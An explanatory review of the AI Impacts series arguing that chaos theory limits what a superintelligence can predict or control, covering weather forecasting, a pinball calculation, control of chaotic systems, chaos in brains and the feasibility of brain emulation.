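# "Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience": Heninger and Johnson on chaos and the limits of AI prediction and control

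## What the post argues, and the chaos theory it rests on

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, published the essay *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, on 7 April 2023. Heninger and Johnson dispute a common assumption in discussions of advanced AI, that the power of a superintelligence would be "practically unbounded". They draw on chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny uncertainties grow so fast that detailed forecasts soon become worthless. They argue that such systems limit what any intelligence can predict, and therefore what it can plan.

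The post introduces a series of six pieces, most of which came out before it. *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics* (Heninger, 2023), about bird navigation, came out on 14 February under the label "Written for engagement". *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), a worked calculation, came out on 29 March. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023), which reviews evidence of chaos at every scale from molecules to societies, and *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) are wiki pages that Heninger and Johnson published on 31 March. The sixth piece is their background report, *Chaos and Intrinsic Unpredictability*, on the varieties of chaos and how people have learned to deal with them.

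### Laplace's intellect and the idea of headroom

Heninger and Johnson dispute the view that a superintelligence could do almost anything, but they first set out the reasons for it. It would be a suspicious coincidence if humans were near the top of the range of possible intelligence, and by 2023 AI systems had already overtaken people at some tasks. The view also rests on an old picture of the world, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyze all this data. For such an intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. If the world is like that, more intelligence always brings more foresight, which helps with nearly everything.

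Heninger and Johnson use "superintelligence" to mean something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, computing power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics. The definition is deliberately generous, so that any limit on a superintelligence also applies to every weaker intelligence, including any AI that people might actually build. The argument depends on the fact that even a superintelligence has to learn about the world through instruments, as everyone else does.

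AI Impacts uses "headroom" to mean the gap between human skill at a task and the best skill that is physically possible. Chess had plenty of headroom, and the best program has been stronger than the best human since 1997. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. A task can also lack headroom because it is so hard that even the best possible performance is poor. Heninger and Johnson call this a "low ceiling", and they set out to prove that some tasks have one. They grant that many tasks still have ample headroom, so the claim has to be proved task by task.

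### How chaos limits a forecast

A strictly deterministic system, which follows fixed rules with no element of chance, can still be chaotic. The logistic map, a standard textbook example, takes a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap between them doubles at each step on average. Twenty doublings multiply the gap by about a million, so by around the twentieth step the two runs are effectively unrelated.

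Chaos requires more than growing errors. Under the rule "multiply x by 1.1", errors would grow exponentially, but x would also grow without limit, and nobody would call that chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) points to a combination of stretching and folding. Stretching pulls neighbouring states apart, and folding brings them back into the same bounded region, where the stretching starts again. No definition of chaos is universally accepted, but most working scientists look for a positive Lyapunov exponent, the number λ for which a small initial gap between states grows, on average, in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which the gap grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

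The growth rule leads directly to a prediction horizon. Let δ be the uncertainty about the system's state at the start, and let Δ be the largest error that still leaves a forecast worth having. The forecast fails at the time T when δe^(λT) has grown to Δ. Solving for T gives:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors double every day, so that λ is about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who can measure the present state to a thousandth of the tolerable error has a horizon of ln(1000)/0.69, or ten days. Instruments a thousand times better extend the horizon to twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement extends it to thirty. Heninger and Johnson mention these "logarithmic returns" only in a footnote, but much of their argument depends on them. Thinking power does not appear in the formula. A cleverer forecaster can reduce the measurement error δ by building better instruments or getting more out of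 their readings, but each thousandfold reduction still adds only ten days.

The formula is a rule of thumb, because λ is an average. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, notes that a positive exponent describes growth averaged over infinite time and guarantees nothing about any finite period. Errors can even shrink for a while, as they do in parts of the Lorenz system, the three-equation model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made famous in 1963. For this reason, and because people make useful forecasts of chaotic systems every day, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable. This is a fair correction to the popular image of chaos, but it does little to weaken the post's argument, which is about what lies beyond the prediction horizon. Werndl's account supports the post there.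 She describes how a set of possible starting states in a chaotic system spreads out like a drop of ink in water. After enough time, knowing where the system started doesn't change the probability of any given outcome.

### From uncertainty to failed plans

With these pieces in place, the post's central argument has four steps:

1. Every forecaster starts with some uncertainty, and part of it nobody can remove.
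2. A chaotic system amplifies this uncertainty until it is as large as the things the forecaster cares about.
3. From then on, no one can reliably predict the particular course of events.
4. Plans that need such a prediction fail, so additional intelligence gains its owner little.

Much everyday uncertainty can be removed with enough effort. It arises because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, and outside influences affect systems that the forecaster treats as isolated. Effort cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from heat and quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle forbids exact knowledge of a particle's position and momentum together, so δ has a minimum, and the horizon T therefore has a maximum that holds for every possible intelligence. This maximum, the ceiling, can be surprisingly low. In Heninger's pinball calculation, an error the size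 of an atom outgrows the radius of the table's disks in 12 bounces.

This is also the post's answer to Laplace. Exact knowledge of the present might well be enough to predict the future exactly (Heninger and Johnson take no position on determinism). But our knowledge of the present is always approximate, and in a chaotic system that isn't enough to predict the future even approximately.

The argument that reliable prediction eventually ends is hard to fault for any system shown to be chaotic at the scale that matters. This is often hard to show, and Heninger and Johnson admit that most systems people care about are much messier than the textbook examples. The step from prediction to planning is weaker because it depends on what agents need, which physics alone cannot determine. Many plans succeed without a detailed forecast. Heninger and Johnson word this step with some care, saying that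 intelligence becomes "much less useful" beyond the prediction horizon and stating explicitly that it does not become useless.

### What remains predictable

A forecaster who can't predict the exact path of a chaotic system may still know the odds very well. In the logistic map above, nobody who starts with six-digit precision can say what x will be at step 100. But for almost every starting point, x spends about 20 percent of its time below 0.1 and another 20 percent above 0.9, so a forecaster can give those odds for step 100 or step 100,000. Heninger and Johnson accept this for relatively simple chaotic systems, and think a superintelligence might be better at such statistics than people are. Where the statistics are stable, a model can also be coarse-grained, which means it follows a few large-scale variables and averages over the chaotic detail without losing anything that matters. A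 program can also sample from the known distribution to produce behaviour typical of the system, though it will not match what the system actually does.

They make exceptions for two kinds of chaos. In non-stationary chaos, the probabilities themselves change unpredictably, so past records are a poor guide to the future. In multistable chaos, the same laws allow several patterns of motion, each with its own averages, and the starting state determines which pattern the system falls into. A forecaster who cannot tell which pattern the starting state leads to does not know which averages apply. Some regularities can persist even in these cases, such as the way a turbulent fluid distributes its energy across large and small eddies, and a superintelligence might find more that people have missed. The exceptions matter to the series because AI Impacts reports that chaos in humans is often both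 non-stationary and multistable.

### The weather as a test case

Weather is the post's main example. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of the atmosphere become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than a guess from historical records for the place and season. Forecasters usually measure skill with the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted pattern of departures from the seasonal norm with the observed one. A perfect forecast scores 1, and the usual threshold for a useful forecast is 0.6. The 10-day figure is still about right on that measure. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Pangu-Weather, a leading machine-learned model, stays above 0.6 for 9.3 days when it forecasts in 24-hour steps.

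Weather forecasts are still improving in small steps. In November 2024, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) upgraded its physics-based model, which improved scores outside the tropics by several percent. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, describe this as the largest gain from a single upgrade since 2011 for the centre's upper-air ensemble forecasts, which combine many runs from slightly different starting states. The centre began issuing machine-learned forecasts operationally in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, these forecasts have errors 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the physics-based model out to 15 days, and they give up to one extra day of warning for rain. Calling forecasts "useless" after 10 days is therefore too strong, at least for ensembles. Averaging over many runs cancels part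 of the random error, and a 2015 estimate puts the limit of ensemble skill at about 23 days.

Researchers disagree about how much further ahead anyone could forecast the weather. The traditional view is more pessimistic than the formula for T, in which the horizon keeps growing, however slowly, as the initial error shrinks. In the atmosphere, errors grow faster in small eddies than in large ones and spread from the small to the large, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the initial error added five days, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain would never reach ten days, however precise the measurements. Meteorologists call this the "real" butterfly effect. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 study and reviews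 later estimates. One estimate is that tenfold better starting data would extend forecast skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Others, from experiments in which a model forecasts a slightly altered copy of itself, give 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim report a conflicting result. They ran a forecast from a past date with GraphCast, another machine-learned model, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times while lengthening the period the forecast had to match. For 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 percent less error at ten days. In a smaller set of 61, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. The longer forecasts needed arithmetic with twice as many binary digits because matching a longer period takes finer adjustments to the starting state, much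 as chaos theory would suggest.

No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because the method requires knowing the following weeks' weather in advance. It is less clear what they imply about the atmosphere, because a tiny change at the start of a chaotic model has large effects a month later, and anyone who already knows the later weather can use such changes to steer the model towards it. Vonich and Hakim reply that the method adjusts only 1.6 percent as many numbers as the forecast has to match, and that the average correction, a stronger tropical circulation, agrees with independent evidence from weather balloons. But the adjusted starting states cut Pangu-Weather's error at four days by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast, so some of the adjustment must be compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

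Machine-learned weather models do not show the real butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues started physics-based models from almost identical states, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in machine-learned models they grew slowly. The team traced this to training data that leave out small and fast motions, and tested the idea on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at coarse time intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than a network of the same design given the full data. Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. Errors in its version with one-hour steps grow more like those in a physics-based model, and its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. That short range may partly result from the network adding its own error at each of its 24 steps a day.

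The two teams interpret the missing butterfly effect differently. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks have learned the average influence of the small scales without inheriting their errors, which helps forecasts but is misleading about the physics. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small-scale errors may hardly disturb the large-scale weather. If so, forecasts would still have a limit, but it would be nearer a month than the two weeks most meteorologists have assumed. Using the extra weeks would require finding the right starting state from observations available on the day, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

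## The pinball calculation, and whether limits on prediction limit control

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger picks a game whose rules are simple geometry, so a forecast can fail only because the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the ball started. Errors in a weather forecast might also come from the model, because nobody can solve the atmosphere's equations exactly.

### Twelve bounces

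The game uses three round disks near the top of a pinball table, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is 5 cm. Heninger leaves out the slope, friction and powered bumpers of a real table. The ball moves at constant speed and bounces off a disk as light bounces off a mirror. The player tries to keep the ball among the disks for as long as possible.

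Suppose the ball approaches a disk slightly off centre. Let b be the distance between its path and a parallel line through the disk's centre, and let θ be the angle between its path and the perpendicular to the surface where it strikes. Then:

b = R sin θ

Now launch a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It strikes the disk at a slightly different angle, and the difference dθ satisfies:

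db = R cos θ dθ

A ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so this difference turns the second ball's outgoing path by 2dθ relative to the first. The two balls then travel at least L before they reach another disk. By that time the gap between them is at least:

2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db

The last step holds because cos θ is at most 1. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, and N bounces multiply it by at least 5^N.

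If two balls start an atom's width apart, about 10^-10 metres, twelve bounces multiply the gap by 244 million, to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball then hits the next disk dead centre, the other misses it. Twelve bounces is a generous estimate of how far ahead the ball's path can be predicted, because glancing hits spread the paths faster and Heninger ignores uncertainty in the ball's velocity.

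Better equipment helps very little. With a launcher accurate to one micrometre, the error takes about six bounces to reach 2 cm. Making the launcher ten thousand times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than six more bounces. Heninger says a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict the ball's path better than people after eight bounces, but that it too would fail by the twelfth.

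### Whether quantum mechanics stops at the atom

Heninger says that no intelligence could know the ball's starting position more precisely than the width of an atom. He argues that, under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, greater precision would make the ball's velocity so uncertain that the forecast would fail after a similar number of bounces. He doesn't work out the numbers, and the claim is wrong for an object as heavy as a pinball.

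The uncertainty principle requires the error in position times the error in momentum to be at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If the position of an 80-gram ball is known to within an atom's width, the smallest possible error in its velocity is about 7 × 10^-24 metres per second. At that speed, the ball would take roughly half a million years to drift one atom's width.

There is room for much more precision before the velocity error matters. A ball moving at 1 metre per second crosses the 5 cm gap in a time t of 0.05 seconds. The best compromise makes the initial position error δ about equal to the drift that the velocity error causes during one crossing. For a ball of mass m this gives:

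δ = √(ħt / 2m) ≈ 6 × 10^-18 metres

Adding the drift brings the total to about 10^-17 metres, and an error of that size takes about 22 bounces to reach 2 cm. Heninger's atomic limit is too coarse by a factor of about ten million, but correcting it adds only ten bounces. On a real table, air molecules and rough disks would make the ball's path unpredictable much sooner than the uncertainty principle would.

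Heninger's appendix, which treats the ball as a quantum wave packet, needs the same correction. The centre of the packet follows the path that ordinary mechanics predicts, while its width grows at the same rate as the error in the calculation above. Heninger calculates that the packet is several centimetres wide after 12 bounces, but a packet with the smallest possible uncertainty would take about 22 to reach that width. Soon afterwards it covers the whole table, and quantum mechanics gives only the odds of finding the ball in any one place, so his conclusion still holds once the number of bounces is corrected.

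### A ball without a player

In Heninger's simplified game, the player acts only once, at the launch. The result then depends on how well the player predicted the ball's path, so a limit on prediction is also a limit on skill. Real pinball has flippers, which let the player respond to the ball during play. Heninger nevertheless draws the general lesson that a player who can't foresee the course of events can't plan for consistently good results.

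Critics who replied online attacked this step. The longest reply called it a non sequitur, because the calculation describes a ball with nobody playing it and so isn't evidence of how well anyone could play. The critic added that the argument doesn't depend on the figure of 12, since Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion from 120 bounces or 1,200. The quantum correction supports this point, because moving the limit from 12 to 22 shouldn't change anyone's beliefs about pinball players. A later reviewer accepted the mathematics but rejected the inference, arguing that the difficulty of predicting a system has nothing to do with the difficulty of controlling it. That goes too far, because controllers need short forecasts, but good players do show that a system can be hard to predict and still be controllable.

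Heninger writes that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, keeping it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. Each catch also removes the accumulated error, so the player never has to predict more than one shot at a time. One critic claims that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, and that fatigue stops them before chaos does. AI Impacts also concedes that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic areas.

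Both sides agree that expert pinball players are cautious. Heninger takes this caution as evidence of a limit on control, while the critic who replied at greatest length says that control usually consists of avoiding trouble. In the critic's toy case, an agent can choose between an utterly unpredictable environment and a guaranteed maximum reward. The best agent takes the reward and never learns anything about the chaos. The reply post *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* similarly points out that the argument in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* would also rule out human planning if "humans" replaced "superintelligence".

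The critics are right that a region where nobody can predict the ball limits a player's score only if the player has to send the ball through it. Heninger is still right that extra intelligence helps little inside the region, and sometimes the player can't avoid it. He guesses that pinball designers know this. He writes in a footnote that careful play makes "a pretty boring game", and some tables release extra balls after a player has used the same ramp a few times, perhaps to bring the chaos back.

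The argument resumed in September 2024 in the comments on Aceso Under Glass' *Applications of Chaos* (2024), a blog post about using chaos theory to reject bad ideas early. The post's test is that a design won't work if the equations it needs could also solve the three-body problem, the chaotic motion of three objects under one another's gravity. Hastings Greer, an enthusiast for trebuchets (medieval throwing machines), commented that a trebuchet, for example, won't win competitions if its builder can aim it only by solving the motion of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Builders choose designs that avoid the problem, much as pinball professionals choose their shots.

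*Applications of Chaos* also includes a small Twitter poll. Of 36 people who said they were engineers, six had told a boss that chaos made a project impossible, and five of them had persuaded the boss. The critic who responded to Heninger at greatest length objected that a boss may simply give in to intimidating mathematics, and cited the pinball essay as an example of the same abuse. The poll can't settle this because it recorded whether bosses agreed, not whether the projects were impossible. Another reader defended the general habit of pointing out impossible projects, since an engineer who recognizes a perpetual motion machine saves a lot of wasted work.

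The critic also accused Heninger of burying the passage about expert players in a footnote that readers of the reposted essay would never see. The passage is actually in the essay's conclusion, one paragraph before the general claim that it undermines, and the footnote adds only the remarks about boring games and extra balls. A reader who searched archived copies found no major edits.

A player who cares only about the score has other options. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, lists dozens. A cheat could push the ball with magnets or compressed air, reprogram the machine's chips, bribe its owner or doctor a photograph of the display. The task there differs from Heninger's problem because the goal is to convince someone else of a high score, and many of the tricks fool a person without affecting the ball. But Heninger's limit depends on the rules of pinball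 as well as on physics, so it does not constrain a player who ignores the rules.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

An agent that can't avoid a chaotic system may still be able to control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits chaos research with making such control possible. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke introduced the best-known method, which uses very small adjustments. A chaotic system contains many unstable periodic orbits, paths that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. The system comes close to one, follows it briefly and drifts away. The controller waits until the system is near the chosen orbit, then adjusts a setting slightly at each pass to cancel the drift.

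The logistic map makes a small example. Write its rule as "replace x with rx(1 − x)", where r is normally 4 but the controller can change it by up to 1 percent. At x = 0.75 the rule gives 0.75 again, so a system exactly there would stay there. Any small error e doubles at each step and changes sign. Changing r by a small amount s moves the next value of x by about 3s/16, so the next error is:

−2e + 3s/16

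The controller can cancel the error by choosing s = 32e/3. Suppose x is 0.749, so that e is −0.001. If the controller does nothing, x moves to about 0.752 and the error doubles. If the controller lowers r to 3.9893 for that one step, x moves to 0.74999 and the error shrinks about a hundredfold.

The controller doesn't need perfect measurements. If it can measure x only to within 0.001, each correction leaves an error of up to about 0.002, but the controller measures again and corrects that error before it can grow. It can hold x near 0.75 for as long as it keeps working. A forecaster who only watches with the same instrument loses track of the system in about ten steps.

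This method has drawbacks. With changes of at most 1 percent, the controller has to wait until x comes within 0.00375 of its target, which happens about once every 180 steps. Small pushes can also hold the system only on orbits it already has, and producing any other behaviour takes much more force.

Critics of the series also point to the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for research on nuclear fusion. Many tokamaks squeeze the plasma into a tall shape that would drift into the wall within a fraction of a second without correction. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network that held the plasma in place by adjusting the magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The network succeeds by coarse-graining, meaning that it controls the position and shape of the plasma as a whole. The plasma inside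 stays turbulent and keeps leaking heat.

Some control methods need no measurements. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough, as the physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained in 1951. For a pendulum of length l whose pivot shakes with amplitude a and angular frequency ω, the condition is roughly a²ω² > 2gl, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm pendulum shaken with an amplitude of 1 cm needs about 32 shakes a second. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the double pendulum as its example. A double pendulum can swing chaotically when it moves freely, but rapid vibration can hold it upright, which removes the chaotic motion and the need to predict it.

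### What control demands

AI Impacts had considered control before most of these critics wrote. Its review of chaos in humans gives two conditions for controlling a chaotic system. The controller must be able to supply signals of the same sort as the uncertainties that the chaos amplifies, and must supply them faster than the Lyapunov time.

On Heninger's table, a ball at 1 metre per second hits a disk about every 0.05 seconds, and an error grows by a factor of e in about 0.03 seconds. A person takes around 0.2 seconds to react. In that time the ball bounces four times and an error grows at least 625-fold, so no human could steer it among the disks. A machine that reacted in a thousandth of a second might be able to steer the ball if it could push the ball or move the disks.

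The speed condition is stricter than necessary, because a correction only has to arrive while the error is still small enough for the controller to undo. The horizon formula from the weather discussion gives the time available if Δ stands for the largest error the controller can correct and δ for its measurement error. A controller with precise instruments or strong interventions can therefore wait several Lyapunov times between corrections, though the wait again grows only logarithmically with precision or strength. The critic who responded to Heninger at greatest length makes a similar, more general point that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. Controlling weather requires much less speed than controlling pinball. AI Impacts considers weather partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, provided that the operator adjusts the inputs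 every day.

The condition about signals is easy to meet in pinball, because a controller can wait until atomic disturbances have grown to a few micrometres and then push the ball to correct for them. The condition is harder to meet in a brain, where AI Impacts thinks some corrections might have to act on single atoms.

A system that is very sensitive at some points need not be very insensitive at others. Many systems do have insensitive regions, including a real pinball table, but among Heninger's three disks every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so the ball can't reach such a region without leaving the disks. This contradicts the claim in the longest of the critics' replies that insensitive regions must exist in any system with very sensitive ones, so a controller can simply steer towards them.

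One reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested also calling chaotic systems "steerable", because their sensitivity to tiny changes lets an agent redirect them with tiny pushes. This reader accepted that a passive observer can only ever predict a finite time ahead, but argued that an agent able to push the system even slightly needs only some finite precision to control most of the system's course as far ahead as it likes. The logistic map shows how this can be true. It also shows why another reader insisted that the agent must keep intervening. If the agent stops when the error is 0.002, the error doubles at each step, and within about ten steps x could be almost anywhere.

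Another reply was that no agent can control a system further ahead than it can predict it. If that means predicting the system's course without any pushes, the logistic map is a counterexample, since the controller holds x steady far beyond the ten steps it could forecast by watching. If it means predicting the system's course with the pushes included, the claim is close to a truism, and the controller satisfies it because its pushes make the system easy to predict.

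The most serious objection to steering, raised by the same reader who stressed continued intervention, is that a small push may not get far when others are also measuring and correcting. An opponent with a faster feedback loop can cancel the push with much less intelligence than it took to plan, unless the push disables the opponent first. Opponents can also make their choices unpredictable by basing them on random numbers the steerer can't influence. The reader saw one way around this, which is to plant something in the system that repairs itself and keeps working towards the goal after contact ends. That would still be feedback control, with an agent inside the system doing the measuring and correcting.

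## Laboratory evidence of chaos in the brain, and what it means for emulation

AI Impacts suspects that controlling a brain might require corrections to single atoms. This would be true only if each scale amplified tiny uncertainties and passed them on to the next, from molecules to cells to networks to the whole brain. *Chaos in Humans* looks for evidence of this amplification in laboratory studies, largely following a 2003 review by the neuroscientists Henri Korn and Philippe Faure.

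### Neurons, alone and in groups

A neuron fires a pulse when signals from other neurons push the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived equations for this process from experiments on the squid giant axon, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide. Their model has four variables, and depending on conditions it can settle into a steady state, cycle periodically or behave chaotically. Real squid axons behave similarly, though some experiments stimulated them in ways very unlike anything in a living squid. A neuron in the spiny lobster is a more natural example, since it operates near the boundary between periodic and chaotic firing and can switch between the two.

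The clearest result for a small network comes from the inferior olive, a part of the brainstem, in guinea pigs. Its neurons oscillate, and coupling them produces chaos, much as hanging one pendulum from another does. Makarenko and Llinás reported in 1998 that uncertainty about the state of these cells doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a million grows as large as the signal after 20 doublings, so a forecast that began with an error that small would last only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Coupling can also suppress chaos, as some neurons that fire chaotically alone stop doing so in a network.

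AI Impacts also argues that chaos must matter to neurons, because sensory neurons in a rat's skin respond differently to chaotic and random inputs. This is weak evidence, since the inputs differ in timing and any cell sensitive to timing would respond differently to them, whether or not the difference was useful to the rat.

### Flashing lights and familiar smells

In 1998 Crevier and Meister studied how the retinas of salamander larvae and humans respond to a flashing light. Below 9 flashes a second, every flash produces the same response. Above 9, the response to one flash hasn't finished when the next arrives, and the responses repeat every two flashes. Above 12, they repeat every four flashes, and above 15 they are chaotic.

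The logistic map reaches chaos by the same kind of repeated doubling as its setting r increases. In theory, the gaps between doublings shrink, with each eventually about 4.7 times smaller than the last. If the first two doublings come at 9 and 12 flashes a second, chaos should begin near 12.8, well below the reported 15. The ratio is exact only for later doublings, so this loose fit doesn't rule the theory out.

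The rabbit experiments suggest a use for chaos. Di Prisco and Freeman recorded electrical activity in the olfactory bulb, which processes smells, and reported in the mid-1980s that it was normally chaotic. When a rabbit encountered a smell it had learned, the activity became periodic, with a different rhythm for each smell. Each rhythm seemed to follow one of the unstable periodic orbits within the chaos, the kind engineers use to control chaotic systems. If so, the bulb stores memories of smells as orbits and can switch to the right one quickly.

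### Recordings from the whole brain

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, each of which picks up millions of neurons. Researchers disagree about whether normal EEGs are chaotic, because certain kinds of noise look much like chaos. AI Impacts considers the evidence for chaos much clearer in epileptic seizures, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. But the physicist James Theiler reanalysed a seizure recording in 1995 and found no sign that one cycle of the rhythm influenced the next, which suggests a regular rhythm with noise instead of chaos.

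*Chaos in Humans* concludes that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale. This fits later work by Toker and colleagues, who found in 2022 that slow electrical activity in the conscious human cortex stays close to the boundary between stability and chaos. But showing that chaos occurs at each scale, in different animals and conditions, doesn't show that it ever links up across scales in one brain. AI Impacts admits that this is hard to establish, but judges it likely for at least some parts of the brain, some of the time.

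The eye is a counterexample. Its rod cells respond to single photons, so a quantum event can affect a whole cell. But the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until it has detected close to ten photons, which filters out much of the randomness.

AI Impacts concludes from the short doubling times that, wherever the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. This treats the doubling time as the prediction horizon. At the doubling rate for seizures, an error of one part in a million takes 6 to 10 seconds to become large. Correcting this barely changes the conclusion, since ten seconds is still a very short forecast of a person.

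### Why finer detail might be needed

A whole brain emulation has to omit some detail. Its builders might model neurons but not molecules, which works only if the molecular detail averages out. Anders Sandberg, who has studied the feasibility of emulation, calls this the problem of scale separation. Engineers solve it in computers by designing each bit to stay at 0 or 1 whatever its atoms are doing.

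Heninger and Johnson argue that brains may have no such scale. If a neuron is itself chaotic, a model of it with only a few variables may not be good enough, and the builders must model its proteins. If a protein also amplifies smaller uncertainties, the builders must model its atoms, and perhaps quantum mechanics.

This argument is convincing if the aim is to predict exactly when a neuron will fire, but finer detail barely helps with that either. Any model's predictions for a chaotic neuron eventually go wrong, and modelling the neuron's proteins only delays this a little. If the aim is a model that fires in the same patterns as the neuron, chaos alone is no obstacle. A well-known model by Hindmarsh and Rose reproduces steady, bursting and chaotic firing with three variables. The argument is stronger for non-stationary or multistable chaos, which Heninger and Johnson single out, because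 a simple model may then get even the statistics of the firing wrong.

The level of detail makes an enormous difference to the cost. AI Impacts collects estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain, mostly from a 2020 summary by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They are in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's estimate of 1958 | 10^11 |
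| Scaling up from the work the retina does | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Number of synapses times firing rate | 10^12 to 10^17 |
| Communication between neurons | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Adding some of the complexity inside neurons | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Proteins, microtubules and dendrites | about 10^21 |
| The brain's energy use | 10^22 to 10^23 |
| Random motion of molecules | 10^43 |

In an informal poll, most experts expected that emulating a brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 floating-point operations per second. Supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022, so a model at the level of neurons is feasible, but a molecular one is not.

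The top figure, 10^43 operations, is a poor measure of how much computing a brain does. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Nearly all of the 10^43 operations would be used to track the motion of molecules, and a molecular simulation of a cup of tea would take an enormous amount of computing for the same reason.

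A full quantum simulation would be even harder. As AI Impacts explains on its blog, each particle adds three dimensions to the equation a computer must solve. With 100 grid points along each dimension, one particle needs a million numbers, two need a trillion and ten need 10^60. Physicists usually avoid this by making drastic approximations, but it is often unclear when these are safe. The brain is far simpler than an arbitrary system of 10^25 atoms, but the reply on the blog includes a guess that it is harder than a two-particle problem.

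### The compass in a bird's eye

*Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics* (Heninger, 2023) gives the series' one worked example of a quantum effect that reaches an animal's behaviour. Many birds navigate partly by the Earth's magnetic field, and they seem to detect it with cryptochromes, light-sensitive proteins in the retina. Light moves an electron from one molecule to another, which leaves two electrons whose spins initially point in opposite directions. The magnetic field affects how often one of them flips. Pairs with opposite spins and pairs with matching spins decay into different products, and neurons in the retina respond to the balance of these products. The theory predicted that weak magnetic fields oscillating millions of times a second would disrupt this process, and birds exposed to such fields do lose their way.

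Heninger infers that an emulation would need quantum mechanics for at least this part of the bird, and maybe for others. But he concedes that the quantum system is simple, and that once someone has calculated how the balance of products depends on the field, the rest of the bird probably needs no quantum mechanics. A commenter on the post jokingly suggested inserting a compass into the model. The joke has a serious point, because an emulation has to reproduce only the signal the sensor sends to the brain, not how the sensor works. Another critic pointed out that every chemical bond depends on quantum mechanics, so the compass is a tiny part of the computing problem.

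The compass theory has held up fairly well. In 2021 Xu and colleagues showed that a cryptochrome from the European robin responds to magnetic fields in a test tube, though this doesn't yet prove that the protein works as a compass in a living robin. The series' other main example, photosynthesis, has held up less well. AI Impacts writes that plants pass on the energy of sunlight more efficiently than they could without quantum coherence. But in a 2020 review, published three years before that page appeared, Cao and colleagues concluded that the relevant coherence fades too fast to help, and that the long-lasting signals in earlier experiments came mostly from molecular vibrations.

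### How far emulation has come

In 2023 AI Impacts pointed out that nobody had successfully emulated even *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists had known since 1986. It suggested a lack of funding as one reason and took the failure as a sign that emulation is harder than people had thought. Missing data is another likely reason. The wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, and in 2023 Randi and colleagues found that signals in living worms often travel in ways the diagram doesn't predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. Lack of funding and missing data are serious obstacles, but neither involves chaos. In December 2024 a team in Beijing published a model of 136 of the worm's neurons that steered a simulated body towards food.

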